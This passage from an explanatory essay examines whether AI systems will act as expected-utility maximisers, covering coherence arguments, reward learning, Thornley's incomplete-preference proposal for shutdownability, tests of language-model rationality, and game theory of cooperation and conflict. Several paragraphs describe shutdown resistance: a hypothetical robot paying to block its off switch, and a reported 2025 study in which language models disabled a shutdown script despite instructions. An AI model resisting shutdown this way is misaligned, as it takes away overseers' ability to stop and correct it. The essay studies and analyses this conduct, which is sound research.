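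Predicting dangerous behaviour therefore requires a separate argument about what AI systems will care about. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that they will pursue goals, but that these arguments don't come from the axioms. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to his post, suggests asking when it is useful to model something as a maximiser. To write down the twitching robot's utility function, we must already know that it twitches, so we learn nothing new from the function. If we know that a chess program is trying to win, we can predict that it will beat us without knowing any of its moves. On this view, when expected utility is a useful model of a system, the system will seem goal-directed to us. This is right, but we still have to find out which systems the model is useful for.

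### What might make AI systems pursue outcomes?

Developers mostly train and select AI systems for results. If they grade a system by how much money it has at the end of a task, a system that pays to trade in circles will score badly, even if its utility function favours circular trades. Training will tend to remove that utility function. Markets have a similar effect, because traders who pay to go in circles have less and less to trade with. This is a much better argument than the one from theorems, but its main premise is about how companies build AI systems, and it supports consistency only in matters that affect the score.

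In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but disputes Shah's conclusion. Her argument seems reasonable for a system that already has preferences over outcomes, because it can satisfy them better by removing habits that interfere with them. A system with no preferences over outcomes doesn't have this reason to change.

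Omohundro thought that systems able to modify themselves would remove their own inconsistencies. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he imagines a program that wants to play both chess and checkers, and so needs a way to decide how much each is worth, which a utility function would provide. But Bales points out that removing an inconsistency can look harmful to the system that has it. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider a change for the worse. The same problem arises whichever of the three preferences the system reverses. It may still reverse one if the cycle is expensive enough, but it has less incentive to do so than Omohundro supposed.

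Defenders can also argue that if a system has a fairly simple utility function over the state of the world, more money, energy and computing power will usually help it, whatever the function is. We could then predict, without knowing its goals, that it will seek resources. But this prediction depends on the system caring about the wider world and being able to affect it, and simplicity alone doesn't guarantee either. Chess programs have been much better than people for many years, and they don't try to acquire computers. They choose only among legal moves and evaluate only positions on the board. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it can act outside the game and cares how many games take place. A utility function can also be simple without favouring resources, as the twitching robot's is.

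### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score what happens and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The aim is to increase

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. This looks like expected utility with reward as the utility. But the formula describes what training selects for, and a system can score well without wanting reward or even representing it. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not determine which of them the agent learned.

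There is a separate question about which goals a developer can express as a reward. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out in 2023 exactly when it holds. They considered preferences over histories and proved that a reward function can represent them if and only if they satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and one further condition. In effect, the condition requires that for any step t and any continuation h,

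u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here the discount γ(t) may depend on the step. Past events can change how much the rest of the history counts, but not how the agent ranks its possible continuations.

Suppose a robot fetches coffee, and the first cup has a utility of 1 while a second adds nothing. The formula gives two cups a utility of 1 + γ, which equals 1 only if γ is 0. But if γ is 0, nothing that happens after the first cup matters, including whether the robot floods the kitchen. The usual solution is to let the robot observe whether it has already delivered a cup. Fetching a second cup then counts as a different step from fetching the first, so we can give the second step a reward of 0.

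Bowling and colleagues' theorem is about which preferences a reward function can represent, so it doesn't establish what a trained system will prefer. It does imply that no reward function can represent incomplete preferences. Developers could still use rewards to train a system to have such preferences, as long as they didn't treat the reward as a description of the system's preferences.

### Giving an AI system incomplete preferences

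Thornley thinks developers should try to give AI systems incomplete preferences, because complete preferences make it hard to build a useful system that lets people shut it down. Suppose a robot could run for one hour and collect 3 coins, or for five hours and collect 10. If it prefers the long run, it has a reason to prevent an early shutdown. If it prefers the short run, it has a reason to cause one. If it is indifferent, it must prefer a short run with 4 coins to the long run with 10, since a useful robot prefers 4 coins to 3 in runs of the same length. It would then have a reason to cause an early shutdown whenever the short run would yield 4 coins.

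Under Thornley's proposal, the robot has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers 4 coins to 3 in a one-hour run, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any five-hour run. Thornley adds conditions on how it chooses under uncertainty. In particular, it rejects an option that is worse than another for every possible length. Suppose that it can spend a coin to make an early shutdown less likely:

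| | Coins if it runs one hour | Coins if it runs five hours | Chance of five hours | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 10 | 50% | 6.5 |
| Pay to block the switch | 2 | 9 | 90% | 8.3 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of coins blocks the switch, but Thornley's robot leaves it alone because blocking costs a coin however long the run lasts. Its preferences would not rule out blocking if blocking cost nothing, and they do nothing to prevent harm before the shutdown. If designers counted a crash as an early end to the run, the robot would also have no reason to spend anything on avoiding crashes, so they would have to count a wrecked robot as still running but collecting nothing.

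An ordinary reward for coins would teach the robot to prefer long runs. Thornley and his colleagues reduce the reward each time the agent repeats a length within a series of runs. In a simplified version, collecting everything available in a run earns 1 the first time the agent picks that length, and 10% less each time than the time before. Over ten runs, an agent that always picks the same length earns about 6.5, while one that picks each of two lengths five times earns about 8.2. If the agent can't tell what it did in earlier runs, it does best by choosing between the lengths at random. In experiments first reported in 2024, simple agents on small grids learned to choose at random and to collect coins effectively at either length. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to favour the longer runs.

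In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave thirteen language models some easy maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer if they asked for another problem. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the script. Under some versions of the instructions, a model did so in as many as 97% of trials, even though it had been told to allow the shutdown. The rate depended heavily on the wording and position of that instruction. The models may have been trying only to finish the problems, but an agent can resist shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake, as a robot does when it blocks its off switch to collect more coins. Developers had not trained these models to lack preferences between runs of different lengths, so the results don't show whether such training would have stopped them.

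## How closely do today's language models fit the theory?

Arguments about advanced AI systems depend on guesses about how developers will build them, but researchers can test the systems that already exist. Most of the tests use language models. Developers first train these programs on large amounts of text to continue a passage, then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks. An experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and its earlier answers won't affect later ones unless she includes them in the question.

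### How the tests work

To measure preferences, researchers usually describe two options, A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. A model's replies are partly random, so researchers often repeat each question and record how often the model picks each option. The model may also pick an option because of its position, so they present the options in both orders.

It is less obvious what to do when a model's choice changes with the order of the options. Suppose a model replies "A" whichever option is labelled A. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) averaged the two orders, so this model would split 50–50 and look indifferent, which completeness allows. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) required the same choice in both orders, so it would record a violation of completeness.

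To test a language model's beliefs, researchers ask it for probabilities or predictions. They check whether the probabilities are consistent with one another, or whether the model revises them as Bayes's rule requires when it gets new evidence.

A model that fails such a test may lack knowledge or skill that the right answer requires. It may also have misread the question, or it might have answered a different wording correctly. A failure is good evidence of inconsistency only if we can rule out these explanations. For example, Qian and He's *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) measures irrationality in models including GPT-5.5 (2026) as the shortfall from the best possible answer. On maths problems, every wrong answer adds to the shortfall, even if the model had no way of finding the right one, so the measure is useful but doesn't test the axioms.

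### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, to choose between pairs of them. They then looked for utilities that would fit the choices, allowing each utility to vary randomly around an average:

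P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. Utilities fitted to some pairs therefore predict the choices in others. These predictions were more accurate for larger models.

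The largest models also had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible ways to answer the three pairwise comparisons are cyclic.

These results concern transitivity, which many theories besides expected utility require. To test expected utility itself, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of lotteries. In the example, an even chance of x or z should have a utility of 0, the same as y. More capable models came closer to this standard, even when the uncertainty was about an event such as an election and they had to judge the probabilities themselves. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

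A mismatch between the two utility scales in the lottery test would not show that a model had violated the axioms, because the scales are derived differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between lotteries, while the utilities here come from how often a model's choice between the same options varies. If an agent chose x over y and y over z every time, its choices would not show how far apart the options were in utility. The rough agreement between the scales in large models is still some evidence for expected utility.

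Cycles are also rare when the options are far apart. If a model chooses the better of two neighbouring options 98% of the time, the formula implies cycles in about 0.04% of evenly spaced triples, compared with 22% if it does so only 60% of the time. An assorted list of 500 outcomes probably contains many easy comparisons.

### A harder test of consistency

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used options that differ less. They started from outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best in one respect. A ladder might run from a government that bans public protest to one that fully protects it. They kept the 100 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, reliably recognised. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

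A model that chooses the fourth version over some rival half the time should choose the fifth version at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often the win rate never fell on the way up a ladder. With reasoning on, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
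| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 set-ups was 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the GPT-5.4 models date from 2026, so age doesn't explain the failures. Larger models weren't always more consistent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning helped most models but not GLM-4.5.

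An inability to identify the better version is unlikely to explain these inconsistencies. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99.4% of the time, yet on two ladders in five, its win rate against unrelated outcomes fell at some step from a worse version to a better one.

The measure is strict, because a model fails if its win rate dips even slightly at any of six steps. If dips were independent and occurred at 8% of steps, a model would pass only 61% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a curve that never falls fits the win rates closely on average. A model can also pass without being sensitive to the differences, since a flat win rate never falls. The curves for Opus 4.6 were unusually flat, which may partly explain its high score.

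The results therefore leave much of Mazeika and colleagues' finding intact. Models rank outcomes fairly consistently when the outcomes are very different, but less reliably when the differences are finer. Their consistency also depends on the subject. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for ladders about life and species, but 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the texts they learned from.

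### Does the question create the preference?

Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they say it may deny such a preference when asked directly. They trust the pattern of choices more than the denial, much as an economist trusts what people buy more than what they say. But buyers pay for what they choose, whereas GPT-4o's answers had no consequences. Requiring the model to answer "A" or "B" also prevents it from saying that both matter equally.

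Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the preferences of leading models, including GPT-4o, varied a great deal with the format of the question. Averaging over formats produces a stable number but can hide this variation. If a model always chooses x under one wording and y under another, the average makes it look indifferent, even though it has a clear preference under each wording.

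A model's choices also depend on its instructions. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to act as if it were afraid, it refused every gamble, however favourable. The economist Isaiah Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout each test. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), he argues that there is no clear reason why a model's answers in different roles should agree. He would still count it as a violation if merely rephrasing a question changed the answers. This distinction seems right, and it implies that the agent we are testing is the model together with its instructions, so results for one role may not hold for another.

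### The four axioms

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues reported tests of all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on several families of models:

- Completeness: the model chooses between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and must make the same choice when they swap places.
- Transitivity: it compares every pair from a set of three options, such as lying to save a life, staying silent and telling a truth that leads to a death. Its answers must not form a cycle.
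- Continuity: it chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It must switch to the gamble only once.
- Independence: it chooses between two lotteries, and then between the same lotteries after the researchers have mixed each with a third. Its preference must not reverse.

Violations were widespread, but models that reasoned before answering consistently had fewer. Tak and colleagues concluded that models that answer immediately often fail to meet even basic requirements of rationality.

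Not all of these failures are evidence of inconsistent preferences. In the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain. This instruction supplies a utility function, so a model that fails has miscalculated, misread the question or ignored the instruction. Reasoning helps with all three. A pass doesn't show much about the model's own preferences either. One sample question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the first, including people who make the Allais choices.

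Other experiments gave no such instruction, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning still chose almost as if it were maximising expected money. It switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher, weighted probabilities almost exactly in proportion, and showed little loss aversion. In these respects it fits expected utility theory better than most people do. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. If it would have this preference whichever colour it had to bet on, no single credence fits its choices, as in Ellsberg's problem.

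Even a correct answer can be hard to interpret. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it would prefer $20 or $30. In its written reasoning, the model noted that it could not receive money, considered what the user wanted to hear, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered "$30", which fits any utility function that increases with money but contradicts the model's own reasoning.

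### Do models follow Bayes's rule?

The cab problem and the Linda problem are poor tests for a language model, because its training data probably include the solutions. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2 on a broad set of questions, including some on base-rate neglect and the conjunction error. Larger models generally scored higher overall, but the questions on these two errors come from published studies, so high scores on them may reflect memory.

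Linlu Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2026 study. They showed language models several flight choices made by a simulated traveller and had them predict her next one. Suppose she is equally likely to care mainly about price or speed. If she cares about price, she picks a cheap, slow flight 90% of the time, and otherwise 20% of the time. After she picks one such flight, the odds that she cares about price are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. After a second, they are about 20 to 1, or 95%. In the study, a Bayesian program's predictions kept improving with more choices, while those of models such as Gemma 2, from 2024, improved little after the first.

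Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate the Bayesian program's predictions, including the wrong ones. This worked better than training them on the traveller's actual choices, probably because those choices may depend on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, while the program's predictions show what the evidence supports. Andrews describes the gains as dramatic and reports that they carried over to new tasks. The models learn to give a Bayesian's answers, but they may do so without calculating any posterior probabilities.

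A model can also update correctly from a bad prior. In 2025 Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, a series of coin flips. The models often started with a bias towards one side of the coin, but changed their predictions roughly as Bayes's rule requires. Most of the error came from the priors, a failure of knowledge that more evidence corrects.

Other tests check consistency without assuming any particular prior. A Bayesian can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her credence on average. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60%, and would raise this to 65% after seeing heads. It must then lower it to 52.5% after seeing tails, because 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 52.5% = 60%. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that models violate this rule, and reduced the violations by training them to be consistent with their own predictions. He also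 cites a 2025 study in which Paleka and colleagues asked models to forecast logically related events. Even models that reasoned at length gave substantially incoherent probabilities, and the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

### Do models act on their own estimates?

A model may make poor estimates and still choose sensibly given those estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this with paid programming work in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025). They offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. The model estimated its probability of success on each contract and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it did the work and learned the result before the next offer. The tests included Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025,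 all with reasoning off.

The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. If a model estimates its chance at 80% when it is really 50%, its estimate implies an average gain of 60 cents per contract, but the actual average is zero. Most models could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

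Given these estimates, the decisions looked roughly rational. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above some threshold, which could depend on its profit so far. At the threshold the model should be indifferent, so if p is the threshold and w is the profit so far,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If the threshold is 60% when the profit is zero, setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were risk-averse in this sense.

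This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers fitted the thresholds afterwards, separately for each level of profit, and a model that accepts nearly every contract will get a very low fitted threshold, whatever its reasons for accepting. They also report that every fitted utility function rises with profit, but their equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 100%. The researchers also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so the apparent risk aversion may just be obedience. In other decision tasks, Yamin and colleagues (2026, cited by Andrews) found that models' stated probabilities do not fully explain their choices.

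The models' overconfidence probably matters more to users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. Reasoning usually reduces violations of the axioms, but it did not improve self-knowledge. In a separate experiment on longer programming tasks, reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models, and Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

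### Scoring and training models on the axioms

Researchers can test a model's consistency, unlike its accuracy, without knowing the right answers. Andrews (current version August 2026) proposes using consistency tests in both evaluation and training. A computer would generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers and calculate how far they are from those of any rational agent. Developers could report the result as a score or use it as a penalty during training.

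For credences, the penalty is the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee himself for each dollar of stakes:

L = max over b of min over s of Σ bᵢ × (tᵢ(s) − pᵢ), where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's credence in claim i, bᵢ is the bookmaker's stake on that claim (negative if he bets against it), and tᵢ(s) is 1 if the claim is true in state s and 0 otherwise. If a model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, the bookmaker should stake 50 cents against each. He makes 10 cents whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.1. The penalty is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

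Andrews suggests measuring inconsistency in purchases as one minus Afriat's efficiency index, where an index of 1 means the purchases are consistent with maximizing a utility function. Models can already do well on simple versions of this test. He reports that GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 in a 2023 study, though the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

A third penalty tests credences and utilities together. Suppose a model with $9 buys four heads tickets at $2 each and one tails ticket at $1. Unless it is risk-loving, its credence in heads must be at least twice its credence in tails. Later the prices are swapped, and with $90 it buys 40 tails tickets and ten heads tickets, which implies that its credence in tails is at least twice its credence in heads. The purchases satisfy GARP, because the model could not have afforded the second bundle the first time, but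 no single credence fits both. Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test to a language model.

His paper contains no experiments, so we don't know how well such training would work. Full expected utility may also be too strict a standard, since it rules out ambiguity aversion, which some people would want in a system that faces real uncertainty. He also warns that coherence is not enough, because a model that satisfies every axiom could have terrible beliefs and goals. A model could avoid the first penalty by giving rain a probability of 50% every day and ignoring the forecast. Andrews therefore intends the penalties to supplement human feedback and tests of accuracy. Training for accuracy may also improve coherence. He cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly and found that its forecasts also became more consistent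 with one another, although they had not trained it for consistency.

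## Does individual rationality lead agents to cooperate?

An agent can satisfy every axiom of the standard theory and still not know what to do when the outcome depends on someone else's choice. Suppose two people each choose heads or tails without talking, and each gets 5 units of utility if they match and nothing otherwise. If the first person has credence p that the second will choose heads, her expected utility is 5p for heads and 5(1 − p) for tails. She should choose heads if p is above 1/2, but the axioms don't determine what p should be. Colman (2003) concludes in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* that expected utility maximisation is undefined in games without added assumptions about what the other players will do.

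A Bayesian might assign a credence to another player's choice just as she does to the weather, but the other player is also trying to predict her. Game theorists usually deal with this by assuming that the rules and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. This assumption doesn't settle whether two players trying to match should choose heads or tails, because both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. People coordinate better than the theory can explain. The economist Thomas Schelling found that 86% of the people he asked chose heads, so two people from such a group would match about 76% of the time. They seem to rely on the custom of naming heads first, which has nothing to do with the payoffs.

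### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the theory recommends defecting, whatever a player believes about the other. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

Playing repeatedly can change the advice. A player who follows the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Let δ be the weight a player gives to each round relative to the one before, because she is impatient or because the game may end. Against grim trigger, her total payoffs are:

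cooperating throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

defecting from now on: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. So if both players give the next round at least a third of the weight of the current one, neither gains by abandoning grim trigger.

However, permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is, so each player again needs a belief about the other. A player who thinks the other will either follow grim trigger or always defect should cooperate in the first round if her credence in grim trigger exceeds (1 − δ) / (2δ). This threshold is 50% if δ is 0.5, but only about 6% if δ is 0.9. When the future matters a lot, it is worth the risk of cooperating once to find out what the other player will do.

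The argument for cooperation fails if both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so what they do in the round before can't affect it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who set out this argument against cooperating in 1957, said that they would not defect in every round themselves.

### One's own choice as evidence

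A player might also cooperate in a single round because she thinks the other player reasons as she does. Let q be the probability that he makes the same choice as she does, whichever she makes. Then

EU(cooperate) = 3q

EU(defect) = q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

and cooperation is better if q exceeds 2/3. Evidential decision theory recommends this calculation, in which an agent weights outcomes by their probabilities given her act, whether or not the act causes them. Similarity matters only if her choice is informative. With these payoffs, her decision to cooperate must raise her credence that he cooperates by more than a third. If she thinks he is 90% likely to cooperate whatever she does, she should defect.

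Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that most decision theorists reject this reasoning because it mistakes correlation for causation. Her choice doesn't affect the other player's, so she gains a unit by defecting whatever he does. Her cooperating is only evidence that he will cooperate too. This objection is less convincing for two copies of the same deterministic program with the same inputs. One copy can't defect while the other cooperates, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A correlation this strong is much harder to justify between two people.

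### Two more difficult games

Cooperation can be a problem even when players' interests coincide. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 6 if both choose High, 3 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Virtually everyone chooses High in experiments, but both matching pairs are equilibria. High is the better choice for a player only if her credence that the other will choose it exceeds 1/3. Colman, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, argues that common knowledge of rationality gives neither player a reason for such a credence, since each has a reason to choose High only if they expect the other to.

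She might assume that he is equally likely to choose either, which makes High worth 3 and Low 1.5. Colman replies that the other player would anticipate this reasoning and choose High for certain, so her credence of 1/2 would be wrong. This is a good objection to her credence but not to her choice, because High is even better if he is certain to choose it. She can also easily form a reasonable credence if she has seen how people play. The difficulty is more serious for game theorists who hope to derive the right choice from individual rationality alone.

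*The Traveler's Dilemma* (Basu, 1994) introduced a game in which common knowledge of rationality determines an answer that is hard to accept. An airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays them. Otherwise both travellers receive the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who made it and minus $2 for the other. If both plan to claim 100, either can get $101 by claiming 99 instead. If both plan to claim 99, either can do better by claiming 98, and so on down to 2. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (2018) quotes Basu's later observation that most people choose 100 or a number close to it, and earn more as a result.

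Expected utility theory requires a traveller to claim 2 only if she is almost certain that the other traveller will. Suppose she has credence p that he will claim 100, and otherwise expects him to claim 2. Claiming 99 is worth 101p and claiming 2 is worth 2 + 2p, so 99 is better if p is above about 2%. Veconlab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game*, a guide to a classroom experiment, points out that the equilibrium is the same however large the reward and penalty are. But if they were $50 instead of $2, p would have to exceed 34% for 99 to be better. A sensible player should care about this difference, and expected utility theory can explain why if we stop assuming common knowledge of rationality.

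Colman suspects that this assumption is sometimes incoherent. In a short version of the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, for up to four turns. Continuing lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 10. If nobody stops, each gets 18. The second player would get 19 by stopping on the last turn, so the first player should stop on the turn before. Working backwards in this way, the first player should stop at once and get nothing. To reach this conclusion, she must predict how the second player would respond if she continued. But continuing would give him evidence that she was not rational in the assumed sense, and we could no longer use the theory to predict what he would do. She should continue if she thinks he is more than 10% likely to continue too.

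### Can Bayesian agents learn to predict each other?

Agents who play repeatedly might learn what to expect from one another. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that they do if each player starts with a positive credence in the strategies that the others actually use, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Bayesian updating then makes the players' predictions accurate in the long run, and if they maximise expected utility, they end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The equilibrium need not be cooperative, since two players who always defect, and expect each other to, are also in equilibrium.

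The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives the example of two players who each believe that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability in every round. Each can learn this probability if the belief is true. But in most games, a player who is learning it will do best by adjusting her choices to what she has seen, so her own probability of choosing heads isn't fixed. Each player is in effect certain that the other is less sophisticated than she is. Because both try to act rationally, each does something the other had ruled out, so both have misspecified models.

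Considering more strategies doesn't necessarily help. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For any deterministic strategy the first player might use, there is an opposing strategy, which Nachbar calls its evil twin, that beats her in every round. If she learned to predict the twin, she would see that she should change her strategy, so her strategy can be optimal only if she can't learn to do so. But the twin needn't be much more complicated than her strategy, so it would be odd for her opponent to consider her strategy possible while she rules out its twin.

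Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, had already proved this for many games. If the players' hypotheses are diverse in the required sense, they can't be sure of learning to predict all the strategies under consideration while also finding a best response among those strategies. His later paper extends the result to players who only approximately maximise expected utility and may choose at random. So learning may fail, though it need not. The 1996 theorem doesn't cover games with a dominant choice, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

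Computer scientists have found a way around the theorem using an imaginary device. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives every agent access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. This randomness violates one of Nachbar's conditions, on deterministic strategies, so the agents can have a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that players who share such an oracle reach Nash equilibria in infinitely repeated games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to predict themselves, and finds that they converge to new kinds of equilibrium. These results show that mutual prediction is logically possible,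 but they don't show that AI systems will achieve it, because no real program has a perfect oracle of this kind.

Kang (March 2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Kalai and Lehrer's approach to language models. Kang accepts that such models don't maximise expected utility exactly, and assumes instead that an agent samples one hypothesis about its opponent, in proportion to its credence, and chooses the best response to that. If its credences in the hypotheses are p₁, …, pₙ and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most

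1 − (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

compared with the best response to all of its credences. An agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives another 10% loses at most 0.18. As evidence accumulates, the loss shrinks towards zero, and under further assumptions play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

One of these assumptions is that the opponent's true strategy is on the agent's finite list of hypotheses, a condition that Nachbar found hard to justify. Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, which played five repeated games against copies of itself. The results matched the predictions, but the model picked its hypotheses from a supplied list, and a program then simulated candidate replies to find the best one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this procedure than about what language models do without it. The theory also gives a reason to expect simpler agents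 to defect. An agent that predicts only its opponent's next move, and responds to that, will settle on an equilibrium of the single round.

### Why rational agents might fight

Agents that fail to cooperate can suffer losses as well as miss gains. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level might fight when all would prefer some other outcome. Clifton assumes that they maximise expected utility and builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations of war to identify three main causes. To illustrate them, suppose that countries A and B both want a territory worth 100 to each, and that a war would do each of them damage equivalent to 10.

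When one side has private information, the other can reasonably risk war. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 10 in the fighting. B would win with probability 20% if its army is weak and 60% if it is strong, and only B knows which. A weak B expects 10 from a war and a strong B expects 50, so these are the smallest shares that B will accept. If A offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If A offers 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak, but when B is strong they fight and A expects only 30. If A's credence that B is strong is 25%, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75 to A, so A should make it. If B is strong, this leads to war, although both would have preferred a split of 40 for A and 60 for B. B could prevent the war by proving its strength, but might refuse if the proof would reveal a secret weapon.

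Agents can also fight because they can't make binding promises. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance next year, when B will be stronger. Fighting now is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. A permanent agreement giving A 65 and B 35 would be better for both. But next year A would accept a share as low as 20 rather than fight, so B would have no reason to honour the agreement. A foresees this and attacks now.

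The third cause is miscoordination. Suppose the two armies are equally strong, so war is worth 40 to each country. Each must commit to a demand of 45 or 55 without knowing the other's demand. If both demand 45, they split the territory equally. If both demand 55, they fight. A country that thinks the other is 60% likely to demand 45 expects 49 from demanding 55 and 48 from demanding 45. If both think this, both demand 55 and go to war.

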